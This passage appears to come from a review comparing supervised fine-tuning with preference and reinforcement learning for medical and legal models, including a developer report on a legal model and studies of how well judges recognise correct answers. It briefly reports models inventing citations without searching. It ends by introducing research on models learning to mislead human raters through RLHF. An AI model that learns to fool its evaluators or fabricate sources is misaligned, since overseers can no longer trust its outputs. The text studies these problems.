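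*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) repeated the card-game comparison and found that accuracy under changed rules rises early in SFT, then falls as training continues. Reinforcement learning mostly restored the accuracy lost later in SFT. If this is right, reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over SFT depends heavily on when the trainers stop SFT.

The claim that "SFT memorizes" is therefore too strong. The original experiment shows that a long run of SFT on uniform demonstrations can teach a model to ignore its instructions. Chu and colleagues also found SFT useful as a first stage because it stabilised the answer format enough for reinforcement learning to work.

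### Medicine, task by task

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on four kinds of medical tasks. The study used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both already trained to follow instructions, and fewer than 5,000 training examples for each task. The series below give each model's results before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

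| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning, correct answers | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes, score from 1 to 5 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Triage by staff (doctor or medical assistant), F1 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Triage by urgency, F1 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Text classification, F1 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |

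**Clinical reasoning** is the study's best test of expert correctness. The researchers took medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA collection, removed the answer options, and had at least two physicians grade each reply. The first two graders agreed on 97 per cent of replies. On the 410 test questions, DPO gave Llama about 33 more correct answers than SFT alone, and Mistral about 29. Both gains are statistically significant, but the better model still got 60 per cent of the questions wrong.

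For each training question, SFT received only the correct answer, while the DPO stage also received a wrong one picked at random from the exam's other options. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the method from the value of seeing thousands of plausible wrong answers. Because those answers came from the exam rather than from the models, DPO also did not specifically target the mistakes that each model tended to make.

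The evidence for summaries is much weaker. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and an older Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones, so DPO was training the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama 2. GPT-4 also graded the results, so an improvement of 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale could easily reflect style.

**Triage.** The models read messages from patients and decided who should reply and how urgently. One physician on the research team had labelled all the messages. DPO clearly improved both models' choice of who should reply. (Mistral's score after SFT is 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results section, but the gain from DPO is significant in both.) DPO also improved Llama's judgement of urgency but made no significant difference to Mistral's.

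When there are only two possible labels, the wrong label adds no information, because anyone who knows that a message should go to a doctor also knows that it shouldn't go to a medical assistant. The gains in staff triage must have another source. DPO ignores whatever the two answers have in common, which may have concentrated training on the decision itself. It also gave the models a second round of training and had an extra setting to tune, $\beta$. The researchers tried four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and three values of $\beta$. If they tried every combination, they had twelve chances to find a good configuration for DPO and four for SFT.

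In the text classification task, the models had to recognise descriptions of a urinary tract infection, which required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. SFT brought both models close to a perfect score, and DPO added nothing. Because SFT left so little room for improvement, this result doesn't show that DPO is useless for simple classification in general.

Savage and colleagues conjecture that SFT strengthens "word-association" reasoning, while DPO gives the model a deeper understanding of complex patterns by contrasting good and bad answers. The experiment didn't measure understanding, and the triage results fit this explanation poorly because the bad answers in that task contain nothing new.

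DPO also needed more computing time. A thousand training steps took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO on the classification task, and 50 and 160 minutes on summaries. The researchers ran SFT until the error on separate validation data levelled off, which makes it less likely that further SFT would have closed the gap. But they did not compare DPO with an SFT model given the same extra computation. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expected the pattern to hold for larger models but did not test this.

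### Scoring style, content and reasoning in Chinese law

A legal opinion can go wrong in many more ways than an answer on a licensing exam, which can be checked against a key. For *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into three dimensions and built a separate reward for each.

- **Style** covers legal vocabulary, objective wording, cohesion, sentence structure and common legal phrases.
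- **Element** covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
- **Chain** covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning, and whether it repeats itself.

A program calculates the Style reward by measuring how far the answer departs from real Chinese judgments, in which sentences average about 65 characters. The calculation doesn't use the question, so an answer that applies the wrong law can get an excellent Style score. For Element, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores each of the four parts from 0 to 1, based on the question and the answer but no reference answer. Fixed rules determine the Chain score where a task prescribes the steps, and the same language model scores Chain for other tasks.

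Cai and colleagues had five open models answer each training question, scored the answers, and made preference pairs from them. They used the Bradley-Terry method to train a reward model for each dimension on these pairs. They then compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. SFT used 1,000 questions, each with its highest-scoring answer as the demonstration. Reinforcement learning started from the resulting model and used another 1,000 questions.

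For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how their scores compare. In its basic form, the training signal for answer $i$ is:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Usual versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. One run rewarded only the final answer, such as the predicted charge or amount of money, and another used the new reward model. Style has no final answer to check, so the first run rewarded word overlap with a reference text instead.

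| Training of Qwen3-8B | Element | Chain | Style, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 53.55 | 3.08 |
| DPO without SFT | 58.13 | 54.47 | 5.21 |
| SFT | 60.62 | 55.99 | 7.32 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the simpler reward | 60.86 | 55.29 | 8.43 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 66.66 | 56.40 | 8.54 |

Each column comes from separately trained models, so no single model achieved all the scores in a row. The scoring methods also differ between columns. GPT-4o graded Chain. Half of the Style score came from GPT-4o-mini, and the other half from comparing textual features with those of real judgments. The Element test uses accuracy or F1 to compare the model's answers with reference answers, without a language model as grader, so good style doesn't raise the score.

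That makes the 6.04-point gain over SFT on Element, an average over five tasks, the most convincing of the three. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points for predicting the length of a prison sentence and 8.0 points for financial calculations. For identifying statutes, predicting the criminal charge and analysing similar cases, the gains were between 3.2 and 4.9 points. SFT had slightly lowered the scores for statutes and charges, and reinforcement learning with the reward model raised both above where they were before SFT.

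On Chain, feedback training scored only 0.41 points higher than SFT. One part of the Chain score concerns the statutes used in the reasoning. SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score on this part from 42.10 to 39.40, and reinforcement learning with the reward model raised it only to 39.55.

Rewarding final answers raised the average score on the Element test by only 0.24 points, which is odd because the test measures final answers. Accuracy on financial calculations fell by 6 points, while the score for identifying statutes rose by 5. Cai and colleagues conclude that a final-answer reward does not depend on how the model reached its conclusion, and that their reward model works better because it also covers the reasoning.

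The benefit may come as much from finer scores as from covering the right legal dimensions. Suppose the model tries a sentencing question six times and gets it wrong every time. A reward that marks answers only as right or wrong gives each attempt a zero, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A reward model that scores the attempts 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on still lets training favor the higher-scoring ones. Cai and colleagues trained their reward models partly because the rubric scores often tied.

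In one of the paper's own tests, reward models selected the best of five answers to each Element question. The answers chosen by the legal reward model scored 66.32, while those chosen by Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored 68.04. The five answering models averaged 49.63. The comparison of training methods didn't include a run with Skywork as the reward, so it's unclear whether the legal categories were necessary for the 6-point gain.

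The SFT baseline is also unusual because it was trained on the candidate answers that a language model had scored highest. Both versions therefore benefited from judgements, and the experiment compares two ways of using them. The reinforcement learning version was also trained on twice as many questions and used a reward model trained on 2,244 preference pairs, so some of its advantage may come from this additional data.

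### Other legal models

Developers of legal models often report one score for a finished system and credit it to the training method as a whole. To isolate the effect of the feedback stage, they have to test the system without it, as three other projects did.

*Legal∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on 450 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO on 6,981 questions about Chinese law. The reward scores the answer for correctness, then gives more credit if the model's written reasoning increased its confidence in that answer. The test covers the same five tasks as the Element test in *LexReward*.

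| Training | Average over five tasks | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.50 | 42.60 |
| SFT only | 67.55 | 45.10 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.95 | 57.30 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning for correct answers | 70.48 | 56.20 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 73.45 | 67.10 |

Adding the full reinforcement learning stage to SFT raised the average across the five tasks by 5.9 points. Three quarters of that gain came from predicting prison sentences, where accuracy rose by 22 points. Gains on the other four tasks ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 points. Reinforcement learning without SFT did better than SFT alone, but it trained on more than fifteen times as many questions, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning makes better use of each example.

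Dai and colleagues got a gain of 2.9 points from rewarding correct answers alone, whereas the final-answer reward in *LexReward* had almost no effect. The two studies used different models and rewards, and Dai and colleagues also used more data, about 7,000 questions compared with 1,000. Final-answer rewards may need more practice questions when a model rarely gets the answer right.

*PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for Chinese legal and government work. The model went through continued pretraining on legal text, then SFT, then a version of DPO that concentrates on questions it still gets wrong. Adding the DPO stage had the following effects.

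| Test | Before the preference stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 60.94 | 60.95 |
| LexEval | 59.53 | 62.15 |
| PoliLegal | 86.85 | 87.35 |

The gain on PoliLegal is ten of its 2,000 multiple-choice questions, which could be chance. On LexEval, the largest gains were in ethics (13.5 points) and memorising law (5.6 points), while the score for understanding fell by 2.3 points. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the reference answer from the SFT data and the rejected answer was a poor one from the model. The loss also included an SFT term that rewarded copying the reference answer, so part of the gain in memorising law could come from training on the hardest reference answers again. Huang and colleagues don't report a run that repeated those answers with SFT alone.

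Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, designed their preference pairs around the mistakes of two very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It works like this:

1. The small model answers a legal question and explains its reasoning.
2. A stronger model diagnoses the errors and writes general instructions for reproducing them, such as "Ignore the time frame when calculating the limitation period".
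3. The stronger model applies these instructions to other questions, writing a flawed answer and then a corrected one.
4. The small model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The pair goes into the training set only if the model favours the flawed answer by more than a set margin.

For the Norland question, step 3 could produce a pair in which one answer gives six years and the other gives two. Step 4 would discard the pair if the small model already identified the six-year answer as correct.

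The models trained with DPO were more accurate than the SFT-only versions in every setting Li and colleagues compared, but the paper shows this in a chart and gives no exact figures in the text. The questions had yes-or-no answers, and another small model, Qwen3-8B, checked the reasoning for errors. As in the medical study, DPO training used flawed answers that SFT did not. LegalDrill chose these answers to match the model's own weaknesses, while the medical study picked its flawed answers at random.

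*WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained without a feedback stage. It was built from the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan through continued pretraining, SFT on 100,000 examples, and retrieval from a legal database. On LawBench, Huang and colleagues report 31.41 for this model and 60.95 for their own, which did have a preference stage. Comparing these two scores would greatly exaggerate the effect of preference training, because Huang and colleagues' model is also about four times as large and started from a newer base that scored 53.99 before they trained it.

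### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Both versions should start from the same SFT model, saved at the point in SFT when it performed best on the kind of questions the trainers care about. Otherwise, as in the card game, feedback training may get credit for undoing the effects of too much SFT.

SFT and feedback training should also have the same information. Preference training normally introduces wrong answers, a reward model introduces the knowledge of whoever judged the pairs, and a reinforcement learning stage often introduces new prompts. SFT can include some of this too. For example, a demonstration could include the wrong answer and explain the mistake: "The two-year period applies to personal injury, so it doesn't cover this contract." If SFT on such demonstrations did as well as DPO, then DPO's advantage over ordinary SFT would probably come from the extra information.

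Computation is harder to equalise. Ouyang and colleagues used about twelve times as much computation to train the largest InstructGPT model as to train the largest SFT model, although both amounts were tiny compared with pretraining. Tuning effort also matters. In *LexReward*, the learning rate for DPO was one ten-millionth, a thousandth of the rate Li and colleagues recommend for LegalDrill. The right rate depends on the model and setup, but the weak DPO result on Element may be due more to this learning rate than to DPO itself.

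A better design would take one SFT model and continue training it in four ways, with the same prompts and the same total compute, including the compute used to generate and grade answers.

| Continued training | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|
| More SFT on the original demonstrations | |
| SFT on random samples of the model's own answers | Whether using the model's own text matters |
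| SFT on the answers that an expert judges best | Whether the expert's judgement matters |
| DPO on the best and worst of those answers | Whether learning from bad answers matters |

A fifth version could use reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same judgements. None of the medical or legal experiments above includes all of these controls.

A law firm or hospital probably cares most about how much expert time each method takes. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to write a demonstration but 15 minutes to compare two answers properly. In 1,000 hours, the lawyer could produce 1,000 demonstrations or 4,000 preference pairs. An experiment that uses equal numbers of each would therefore understate the practical advantage of preference pairs, provided the lawyer can really judge answers that quickly.

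Practitioners should run the final test without knowing which model wrote which answer, and should check the claims against their sources. They should not rely on the judge that supplied the reward, because the trained model will have learned that judge's preferences along with its knowledge. They should also record the length of each answer, the number of false claims and how often the model abstains, because shorter answers and refusals can both lower the error count.

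The test also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the two versions. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 33 to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 740 questions for each version if the two versions answer different questions. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that number. Some questions should also depend on law that changed after training, with the new text in the prompt, to test whether the model applies that text or repeats the old law.

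## A developer's report: how Thomson Reuters trained its legal model

Thomson Reuters, the publisher of Westlaw, launched its own language model in August 2026. The technical report, *Thomson*, explains why the researchers dropped SFT as a separate stage and how they tried to make feedback reward legal substance. It gives no results for a version trained with SFT instead, so it is better evidence about how to design feedback than about how much feedback adds.

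### From Qwen to Thomson

The large version of Thomson began as Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Qwen's developers had already trained it to follow instructions and reason through problems. The Thomson researchers then continued in five steps:

1. Value realignment changed how the model answers questions on politically contested topics. The researchers edited its parameters directly, then used DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer followed a public written constitution. They call the result Snowdon.
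2. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict 200 billion tokens of text. About a third came from the company's documents, a third from text that a model had generated from those documents, and a third from general material meant to limit forgetting. The researchers then took a weighted average of the old and new parameters, which restored most of the general ability that the model had lost.
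3. A first DPO stage used preference pairs on a wide range of legal and general questions.
4. A second DPO stage used pairs from research tasks in which the model plans, searches and writes a report.
5. Reinforcement learning began with single answers and moved on to complete research tasks.

A small version started from Qwen3.6-35B and went through the same steps except the fourth. For the large version, continued pre-training took about 54 per cent of the computation, reinforcement learning 44 per cent and the two DPO stages about 1 per cent. The company says the final training run cost under $450,000 and the whole project about $40 million.

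### Imitation without an SFT stage

The researchers dropped SFT because they found that plain SFT quickly damaged the model's general ability, even when the examples covered many subjects. DPO did much less damage. They base this on their own earlier study of forgetting and give no figures for Thomson.

Their objection is that SFT destroys some of what a model has already learned, and it applies most strongly to a model that has already had instruction training. A raw base model has less to lose, and it still needs some kind of training to answer questions.

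They also kept a good deal of imitation. The text for continued pre-training included some instruction-style examples and company documents rewritten as tasks. The DPO loss had an SFT term as well:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar g(y_w) - \bar g(y_l)]\big) + \alpha_c\,\bar L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$$

- $\bar g(y)$ is the gain from the ordinary DPO loss divided by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't count for more just because they are long.
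- $\bar L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$ is the average SFT loss per token on the preferred answer.
- $\alpha_c$ is the weight of imitation for dataset $c$.

The researchers set $\alpha_c$ high for datasets with strict factual answers or a fixed output format. They set it low or to zero where the preference concerned style, helpfulness or refusing harmful requests, because those tasks have many acceptable answers. In the second DPO stage, they used one modest weight throughout.

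The SFT term addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less probable. Suppose $\beta$ is 5. In one case, training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.1 per token and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.1. In another, it lowers the preferred answer's by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.3. The gap between them grows by 0.2 in both cases, so the preference part of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 in each. With $\alpha_c = 1$, the SFT term falls by 0.1 in the first case and rises by 0.1 in the second, so training favours the first.

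A limitation period is a good candidate for a high weight. Making "two years" less probable doesn't help the client if the model outputs "four years" instead.

### Preference pairs that target substance

To keep the judge from falling back on style, the researchers showed it a document in which an expert had already dealt with the question. They built these pairs by working backwards from the document:

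1. A language model checks whether the document has enough substance to support a difficult question.
2. A model writes a question that the document answers. The question has to include all the necessary facts, because the models that answer it will not see the document.
3. Several models answer, including the one in training.
4. A judge with access to the document compares the answers and chooses a preferred and a rejected one.

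For some of the answers, a critic read the document and gave the model one hint at a time. The critic could tell the model to carry on, add a missing point, correct a mistake or stop. The model wrote all the reasoning itself, so the answers stayed close to on-policy even though the document guided them.

The researchers show the judge the document so that it can catch what they call a "strong-sounding but subtly incorrect candidate". In the Norland example, a judge with an expert's note on section 12 could reject the polished two-year answer, provided the note is up to date. The judge might also mark down a sound answer that relies on a different authority, and the researchers give no error rate for its choices.

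Another method needs no judge to compare answers. A language model reads a court opinion and extracts a graph that links the facts, the legal issues and the rules. A program then follows the links from one issue to the rules the court used to decide it. Those rules become the preferred answer, and other rules from the same opinion become the rejected answer.

In the researchers' example, prosecutors had allegedly directed a police investigation before anyone was indicted, ordered that DNA not be tested, and coerced witnesses to impede a later cold-case investigation. The model had to identify the rules that mattered most in deciding whether the prosecutors had qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from some lawsuits.

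| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Qualified immunity protects officials who did not violate clearly established law or who acted reasonably. | A municipality can be liable if its own policy or custom caused the injury, but not merely as an employer. |
| A complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. | District attorneys acting in a quasi-judicial role represent the state and have immunity when sued in their official capacity. |
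| Prosecutors have absolute immunity for work closely tied to court proceedings, but not for unrelated investigative work. | |

Both rejected rules come from the same opinion, so checking that the source exists would not reveal the problem. The rules concern the liability of the county and the prosecutors' office, so they don't answer the question of whether these prosecutors are personally protected. The Stanford audit found similar errors in commercial tools.

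The third preferred rule is less obvious because the court stated it when discussing a neighbouring issue, absolute immunity, though it applied the rule to the same facts. The program found the rule by following the links through those facts. But if the language model gets a link wrong, training on the resulting pair can teach the error.

### Answers written without a search

For the second DPO stage, the researchers recorded models doing research tasks and selected individual steps. They reran each step with several models while keeping everything before it the same, so the resulting answers differed only in that one decision.

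The researchers found that models sometimes wrote a complete answer at the first research step without searching, even though they had search tools. Since the models had fetched no documents, the researchers counted every link in these answers as invented. A typical answer had seven such links. Every model they tested sometimes skipped the search, but the worst did so about a hundred times as often as the best.

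One task asked for quotations and policy positions from Nordic leaders on the future of the Arctic Council. The rejected response attributed a statement to Norway's foreign minister and included a plausible Reuters link. The preferred response contained three searches and no answer.

A program can label such pairs reliably because it only has to check whether the model searched. The pairs teach a model when to look something up, which Verma's model had failed to learn from expert traces, but they can't teach it to interpret what it finds.

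The researchers used a different method for steps where the model condenses documents or writes the final report. A judge split each text into claims and checked them against the retrieved documents. The researchers used the highest-scoring text as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one if their scores differed by at least 0.10.

One of these pairs came from a question about Scottish rules on McKenzie friends, lay people who assist litigants without lawyers in court. The retrieved document was an English practice note, and both summaries said that it did not cover Scotland. But the rejected summary also said that courts let McKenzie friends speak for a litigant "in exceptional circumstances", a condition that is not in the note, and added a case citation that is not there either. The judge gave the rejected summary 0.71 and the preferred one 0.94. A lawyer would have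 to compare the summary with the note to find either problem.

### What DPO changed before reinforcement learning

The first DPO stage raised the large model's legal summarisation score by 5.6 per cent and its legal reasoning score by 4.7 per cent. Its coding and writing scores each fell by about 3 per cent.

The researchers used DPO mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce good answers that the model produces. They therefore measured the expected best reward from $k$ attempts at a task. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, a single attempt chosen at random scores 0.5 on average. The best of two scores 0.73 on average, and the best of three scores 0.9.

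DPO raised the expected reward for every number of attempts tested. The researchers had kept the test tasks out of DPO training. These tasks covered summarisation, everyday questions from experts, citation quality and questions about the model's identity. DPO therefore avoided the trade-off that Verma had measured in reinforcement learning, where first attempts became more accurate but the model could solve a narrower range of questions.

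These scores come from the same rewards that the next stage would use, so they show that DPO made the model a better starting point for that stage, but not how much DPO improved the finished model.

### Rewards for reasoning and citations

For reinforcement learning, experts wrote questions from their own fields and helped refine the rubrics. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so good writing can't easily make up for a serious weakness. For example, three scores of 7 and one of 1 give 4.3, while an ordinary average would give 5.5. A draft of the wrong type of document scores zero.

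These rubrics grade the quality of the reasoning. The researchers did not use them to grade correctness because a judge that can't look up the law can't check it reliably. Other rewards do more of that work. For research reports, experts listed the points that a good answer must cover. Several further rewards concern citations:

- Each cited authority must exist in the database.
- The written citation and its link must lead to the same document.
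- Citing the same source repeatedly earns less than citing different ones.
- Citations must follow the required format.

A factuality reward then compares each claim with the sources cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim earns 1 point and a partly supported one earns 0.5. A claim with no source earns 0.1, one with an irrelevant source earns 0.05, and one contradicted by its source earns 0. The reward is the average over all claims. Because an irrelevant citation earns less than no citation, the model can't gain by attaching links at random. A claim with no support of its own can still earn full credit if it follows from claims the judge has already verified.

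During the small model's first stage of reinforcement learning, the share of claims supported by their sources rose from about 47 to 65 per cent. The share without a source fell from 13 to about 1 per cent, and the share with irrelevant sources fell from 19 to 14 per cent. But the share that contradicted their sources peaked at 9.0 per cent and ended only 0.2 percentage points below its starting level.

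An answer with a perfect score for support could still contain legal errors, such as relying on an accurately reported case that a later court has overruled.

The judges' scores also vary at random. To measure this, the researchers had a judge score the same answers several times and compared the variation in each answer's scores with the differences between answers. They rejected setups in which the random variation outweighed those differences. A judge can be consistent but wrong, so they also compared judges with experts.

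### Turning lawyers' judgement into data

Thomson Reuters had unusual access to legal experts for this work. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes partner-level lawyers spending months on rubrics for difficult research questions. A good answer might need fifteen components, and an answer with only nine could still seem plausible. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing which answers best suited a client in a particular position, jurisdiction and stage of a case.

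Recent commercial practice mattered as well as legal knowledge. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, is often heavily negotiated in a commercial contract but is rarely the main issue in a confidentiality agreement. A model that flags it as equally urgent in both has identified a legal issue, but it wastes the lawyer's time on a minor point in the confidentiality agreement.

Experienced lawyers can also disagree about which answer is better. Training on their choices without resolving these disagreements would, in Kardos-Nyheim's words, teach a standard "vaguely acceptable to everyone rather than correct according to anyone". The technical report's workflow is meant to prevent this. Experts first mark a small, deliberately difficult batch independently. They discuss their differences, revise the guidelines and then mark the full set. Disputed items go back to them, and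 a neutral expert decides any they still can't agree on.

The researchers recommend measuring agreement among experts before finalizing the labels, but they don't publish a figure for their own experts. This makes it hard to tell how consistent the standard behind Thomson Reuters' training was.

### Comparing Thomson with its starting model

The fairest published test of what the training achieved gave every model the same research tools and 53 legal questions. Language models judged the resulting reports on factuality (how well the cited sources support the report's claims) and completeness (how many of the experts' required points the report covers).

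| Stage | Large: factuality | Large: completeness | Small: factuality | Small: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| After value realignment (Snowdon) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The researchers emphasise that the large model's factuality rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but this reversed only part of the earlier drop, though most of it. The large Thomson wrote more complete legal reports than the original Qwen, with slightly weaker support. The pattern was the same in tax and journalism.

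The small model's factuality rose above Qwen's in all three fields, including a jump from 0.68 to 0.89 in tax. According to a footnote in the technical report, only the small model received the factuality and citation rewards described above. That fits the idea that feedback improves what it measures, but the two models also differed in size, starting point and training stages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

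The results on overruled cases are more worrying. In this test, the user tells the model to write an argument that relies on a precedent, even though authoritative information shows that a court has overruled it. The researchers combine the score with one for noticing missing facts. If the combined score is a simple average, the original Qwen scored about 81 on overruled cases, Snowdon 33 and the large Thomson 63. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99. Later training recovered much of what realignment had damaged, but Thomson remained more likely than Qwen to rely on overruled cases. Its score for noticing missing facts did improve, from 52.7 to 57.9.

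On seven public legal benchmarks, the large Thomson model averaged 69.6, up from 63.2 for Qwen. Feedback training can't be credited with the whole gain, because the model had also been trained on a great deal of new legal text. When the researchers gave models the same later training, those with strong continued pre-training did better on both legal and general tests than one without it.

### The blind expert study

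The researchers also asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson with five commercial systems. The editors wrote 3,035 tasks, 2,009 of them legal, based on how they would use such a system at work. For each task, they saw two anonymous answers in random order, one from Thomson and one from a randomly chosen commercial system. They chose the better answer or neither, then rated each answer separately.

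*Thomson* reports the results below for legal tasks. The last three columns give Thomson's lead in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rival | Preferred Thomson | Preferred rival | Legal soundness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | +0.6 | +7.9 | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | +2.4 | +7.5 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | +1.6 | +9.5 | +9.1 |
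| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | −1.2 | +6.5 | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | +0.8 | +5.1 | +7.2 |

Thomson won clearly against every rival, though the editors didn't rate its answers much higher for legal soundness. With roughly 400 legal tasks per rival, a difference of one or two points in soundness could be chance. Its leads in completeness and usefulness are larger and more consistent. Completeness is part of expert correctness, so the editors' preference reflects more than style.

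However, Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals searched the web. When the researchers compared Thomson with a version of itself that had only the news search, the editors preferred the full system on 57 per cent of legal tasks and the restricted one on 24 per cent. That margin is about as large as Thomson's lead over its rivals. The databases may therefore explain much of that lead, although the restricted version was at a further disadvantage because it could not search the web.

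On general tasks, where legal databases help less, the results were closer. The editors preferred Thomson 43 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 40 per cent, but rated Terra 9.3 points higher for usefulness.

This was also the company's own study. Under the published protocol, raters judge whether an answer is legally sound but don't have to open the authorities it cites. Links to Westlaw could have revealed which answer came from Thomson, even with the names hidden.

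### Outside assessments

Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who writes LawSites, examined the company's first benchmark results in the summer of 2026. Thomson came first in three of seven categories, but both GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on LegalBench, the best-known legal test. Ambrogi noticed that Thomson had used extra computation when answering, while GPT-5.5 had run without its reasoning mode. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that the extra computation had raised Thomson's average from 0.787 to only 0.789.

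Ambrogi also objected that comparing Thomson using Westlaw with rivals using web search mostly tested the sources. Kardos-Nyheim reports factuality scores from that comparison of 0.83 for Thomson and 0.65 and 0.68 for two leading models, and treats the gap as evidence of reliability. But the original Qwen, before any of Thomson's training, scored 0.85 with the company's research tools. Hron told Ambrogi that when four models had access to the company's content, their overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, with Thomson at 0.89.

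The reverse test, with web search only, gave similar results. In LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), company researcher Andrew Bean said Thomson was in the same range as the other models but "certainly not the leader yet".

In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) quotes two academics who had tried the model. Jonathan Choi of Washington University asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude difficult questions from a corporate tax class. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson's answers overall and especially liked their links to legal treatises. Samuel Dahan, who directs legal AI labs at Queen's and Cornell, found Thomson's citations "generally competitive with leading frontier models" on Canadian employment law. The company selected both quotations and published no detailed results with them.

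Vals AI has also run some of its own benchmarks on the large model, which scored 73.4 per cent on legal research and 44.0 per cent on tax when it answered in a single pass. Thomson Reuters has released the parameters of the small model, the version that received the citation rewards, for academic and non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check its citations. The editors in the blind study, however, compared the large model.

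## Studies of the judges: whether feedback measures correctness

Feedback training teaches a model to meet the judge's standards, so it can teach correctness only if the judge can recognise a correct answer. Even the attorney editors who compared Thomson with its rivals were not required to open the cases it cited. Several groups have measured how well different judges can tell correct answers from merely polished ones.

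### Lay readers

The crowdworkers who rated the ChatGPT copies highly were judging general questions. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay people judge legal advice. Its 18 questions covered UK traffic, planning and property law and were modelled on real posts to a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. Readers then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice.

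| Condition | Readers | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, new readers | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Readers who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. When readers knew the source, the difference was not significant. Another 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of text apart and did only a little better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59 per cent of the time.

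The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so length doesn't explain the preference. They were harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. The format may also have put the lawyers at a disadvantage, since they rarely advise a client in one paragraph.

Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the study does not show that readers preferred worse advice. In one published example, the writer's father had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described an offence of causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket was issued under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with breaches of traffic orders, and stated the maximum fine. A reader who doesn't know the Act has no reason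 to trust the lawyer's answer more.

### Raters with a few minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model trains on such judgements. They used reinforcement learning to further train two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters each. One model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

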